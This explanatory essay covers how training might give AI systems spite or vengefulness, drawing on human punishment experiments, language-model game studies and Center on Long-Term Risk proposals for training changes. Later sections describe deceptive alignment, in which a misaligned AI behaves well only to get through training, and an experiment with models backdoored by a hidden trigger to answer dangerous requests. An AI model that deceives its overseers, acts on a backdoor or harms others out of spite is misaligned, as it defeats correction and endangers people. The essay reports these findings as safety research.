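*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) reports an experiment in Zurich in which 111 men played 54 one-off games. In each game, the man and a bystander entrusted money to a third player, who received an enlarged sum and could return up to half of it or keep it all. The man could then spend up to 5 francs of his own to reduce the third player's earnings, at a price of 0.5 for each unit destroyed. The third player would learn of the punishment in some games, but in others he would never be told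 and couldn't work it out from what he was paid, so the punishment could not deter him.

The men still gave more punishment to players who had kept everything than to those who had been fair, even in secret. They punished less when a computer had decided what to return, so envy of a richer player doesn't fully explain the punishment. If a man pays 0.5 per unit for a secret punishment that brings him nothing else, his harm weight towards that offender is at least 0.5. The sums were small, but this is far above the 0.01 at which the surrogate goal in the example stops working.

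The men punished more often and more heavily when the offender would learn of the punishment, so deterrence or a wish to send a message also motivated them. They rated retribution low as a motive, but their ratings barely correlated with how much retributive punishment they had carried out.

*'It's Not About the Money. It's About Sending a Message!'* (2020) found very little evidence that people want offenders to suffer as an end in itself. Many wanted the offender to understand why they were being punished, and deterrence alone couldn't explain this wish. An avenger with this motive might accept a milder punishment that got the message across. *Does suffering suffice?* suggests that people who punish in secret may do so out of habit, because they normally have a reputation to protect. Someone with that habit would still carry out the threat in the example, even if nobody could see it.

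### How training could produce spite

Training an AI system strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so it could favour spite much as evolution may have favoured anger. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways this might happen.

Spite could act as a commitment device. If systems train by bargaining with each other, a system that visibly prefers revenge to backing down gets more concessions. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this especially in games like Chicken, where daring becomes less rewarding as the other side becomes more likely to dare. However, theoretical models suggest that training doesn't favour such preferences if the other agents can't observe them.

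Ranking agents against each other rewards harm more directly. Suppose an agent's score is the amount by which it beats a single rival. If it gives up 10 of its own payoff to reduce the rival's by 100, its score rises by 90, as if its harm weight were 1. If the score compares it with the average of several others, hurting one of them raises the score less, and with ten others the same harm leaves the score unchanged. An agent trained this way may learn to care only about its rank, in which case it would leave others alone when it wasn't being scored. Or it may learn to want others to do badly. Both kinds of agent earn the same score during training, so the score gives no reason to expect one over the other.

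Spite may also come from faulty generalization, in which a system applies what it learned to situations where that learning no longer serves its original purpose. The center gives an example in which agents learn to cooperate because each will punish a single defection forever. Since nobody defects, nobody carries out the punishment during training, so training does not discourage agents from making it far too harsh. A simple wish to hurt defectors may be easier to learn than a calculation of how much punishment deters. The center compares this to religious doctrines that condemn sinners to eternal torment. Such doctrines are hard to predict from the usefulness of deterrence.

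The remaining route is imitation, since a system that learns from people who retaliate at a loss to themselves could acquire their taste for retaliation. Copying human mistakes that involve no malice could also contribute. For example, negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and a system that copied this mistake might treat ordinary bargaining as a conflict.

### What language models have picked up

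Language models learn from human writing, so they are a natural place to look for imitated vengefulness. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 4,068 participants simulated by four models with 1,017 people. Each watched someone divide 30 points with another player, and could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's share to nothing. The game was anonymous and was played only once.

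The models punished more often than people did and gave less weight to the points they lost by doing so. They punished a 16 to 14 split almost as readily as a 20 to 10 split, even when they had to give up as many as 9 points to destroy 16. Asking participants to report their emotions also increased punishment, and the effect was larger for three of the models than for people.

The number of points the models gave up to punish is a poor estimate of a harm weight, because a language model has no use for points. The models may also have been applying a rule that any unfair split deserves punishment. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to how many points they would lose than the older type of model was. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

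Models show little sign of revenge in group games. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone and can pay to punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The models mostly punished those who contributed the most, which is harmful but not retaliatory, since they started before they had any history to react to. In a similar game, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models preferred rewarding others to punishing them, whereas people did the opposite.

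Models also seem to attribute malice to others less often than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had Google's Gemma 4 12B explain why a fictional employee had reported colleagues for misleading customers or kept quiet. At most 1% of its answers cited a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 8.5–16.3% for people. Adding one sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised the model's share to 55–93%. Measurements of the model's internal activity in a related scenario suggested that it wasn't attributing more malice internally than its answers expressed.

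Wu and Shi studied the motives that a model attributes to other people, which may differ from its own. Still, the jump after one sentence suggests that a model can readily understand revenge without showing it by default. An evaluation that never gives the model a grievance could therefore miss vengefulness.

### Changing what training rewards

Penalties, payments and surrogate goals all become less effective once an agent values harm, so it would be better not to create one. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes scoring agents by their absolute results instead of their rank. In the contest with one rival, the agent would then lose 10 by doing the harm and gain nothing.

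Absolute scoring doesn't help in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The center would replace such games with tasks that teach the same skills, unless a safety method depends on the game. One such method is Debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a judge can catch their mistakes. The center would also remove games that resemble Chicken.

Developers could also reward agents for benefiting others. If an agent in the two-player contest received a bonus for each unit its rival gained, the bonus would have to exceed 0.9 to make the harm a net loss for the agent. A small bonus would therefore do little to counter the incentive that strict ranking creates.

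Developers could counter imitated spite by filtering the training data and telling the people who demonstrate behaviour how to handle conflicts. They could counter spite that comes from faulty generalization by searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalizing spiteful responses. The search would reveal punishments that an agent would otherwise never have to carry out in training.

All of this requires distinguishing spite from justified punishment, since an AI that never punished anyone could not deter exploitation. The secret punishments in Zurich suggest a test. If an AI accepts a loss to punish an offender, and neither the offender nor anyone else will ever find out, deterrence can't be the reason. But the AI would have to believe that the punishment was secret, and models that recognize they are being tested may not believe it. The center also thinks developers would need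 evidence that the changes don't make their systems much less capable.

### Shaping an AI that stays misaligned

The center expects these changes to matter most if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. It focuses on preferences because agents tend to protect what they value, so a preference shaped in training may last when other traits don't. But developers who can't align an AI may not be able to remove its spite either.

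How much influence developers have over an AI's goals depends on how those goals form. Under high path dependence, early training has lasting effects. A system first picks up motives that help it score well, such as hurting anyone who defects, and these later combine into a stable goal. The system may then behave well only so that it can pursue that goal after training. To influence that goal, developers would have to predict both which motives a training method produces and how those motives combine.

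Under low path dependence, the outcome depends only on the scoring rule and the kinds of solution the network tends to find. A less spiteful scoring rule helps if the system learns goals close to that rule and applies them as intended in new situations. It doesn't help if training tends to produce deceptive alignment, in which a system with other goals performs well to get through training, because such a system could score equally well whether or not it was spiteful.

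Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, argues that partial influence over a deceptive system may still be possible, because the system probably uses some of the same machinery for its real goals and its good behaviour. He and his colleagues trained three models to answer dangerous requests helpfully whenever they saw a hidden trigger. Ordinary refusal training without the trigger hardly changed this behaviour. They then taught the models to prefer refusing to answering, and a useless answer to a useful one. This considerably reduced the most harmful answers to requests with the trigger, although the models also refused less often.

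The result shows that developers can sometimes alter bad behaviour they never see during training. It is weak evidence about spite, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves and it involved dangerous information, not spite. Stastny also cautioned that language models react strongly to training on any unlikely text, so a meaningless change might have a similar effect.

### Worse deals for a less spiteful AI

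Removing an AI's spite might backfire. If the AI shares human aims, misaligned competitors may offer it worse deals when it seems less spiteful. The center expects this effect to be small, because competitors may not notice the change or may have already fixed their bargaining policies. If alignment has failed, the worse deals go to a misaligned AI, which people have less reason to protect.

How convincing the reply is depends on where the spite came from. If it came from ranking, imitation or faulty generalization, others may never have known about it, so the AI loses little bargaining power when the spite is removed. But spite works as a commitment device only when others can see it, and they could then also see that it was gone. An AI might still lose little if it had learned spite among transparent training partners and later faced opponents that couldn't inspect the AI.

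Developers must choose a training method before they know whether alignment will succeed, which weakens the argument that only a misaligned AI would suffer. The center nevertheless considers reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

An AI without spite (s = 0) could recover some of the lost deterrence by binding itself to retaliate, if others can verify the commitment. Unlike anger, a commitment can set the severity of the retaliation in advance. It can also replace the retaliation with a harmless substitute, which an AI without spite has no reason to reject after a refusal.
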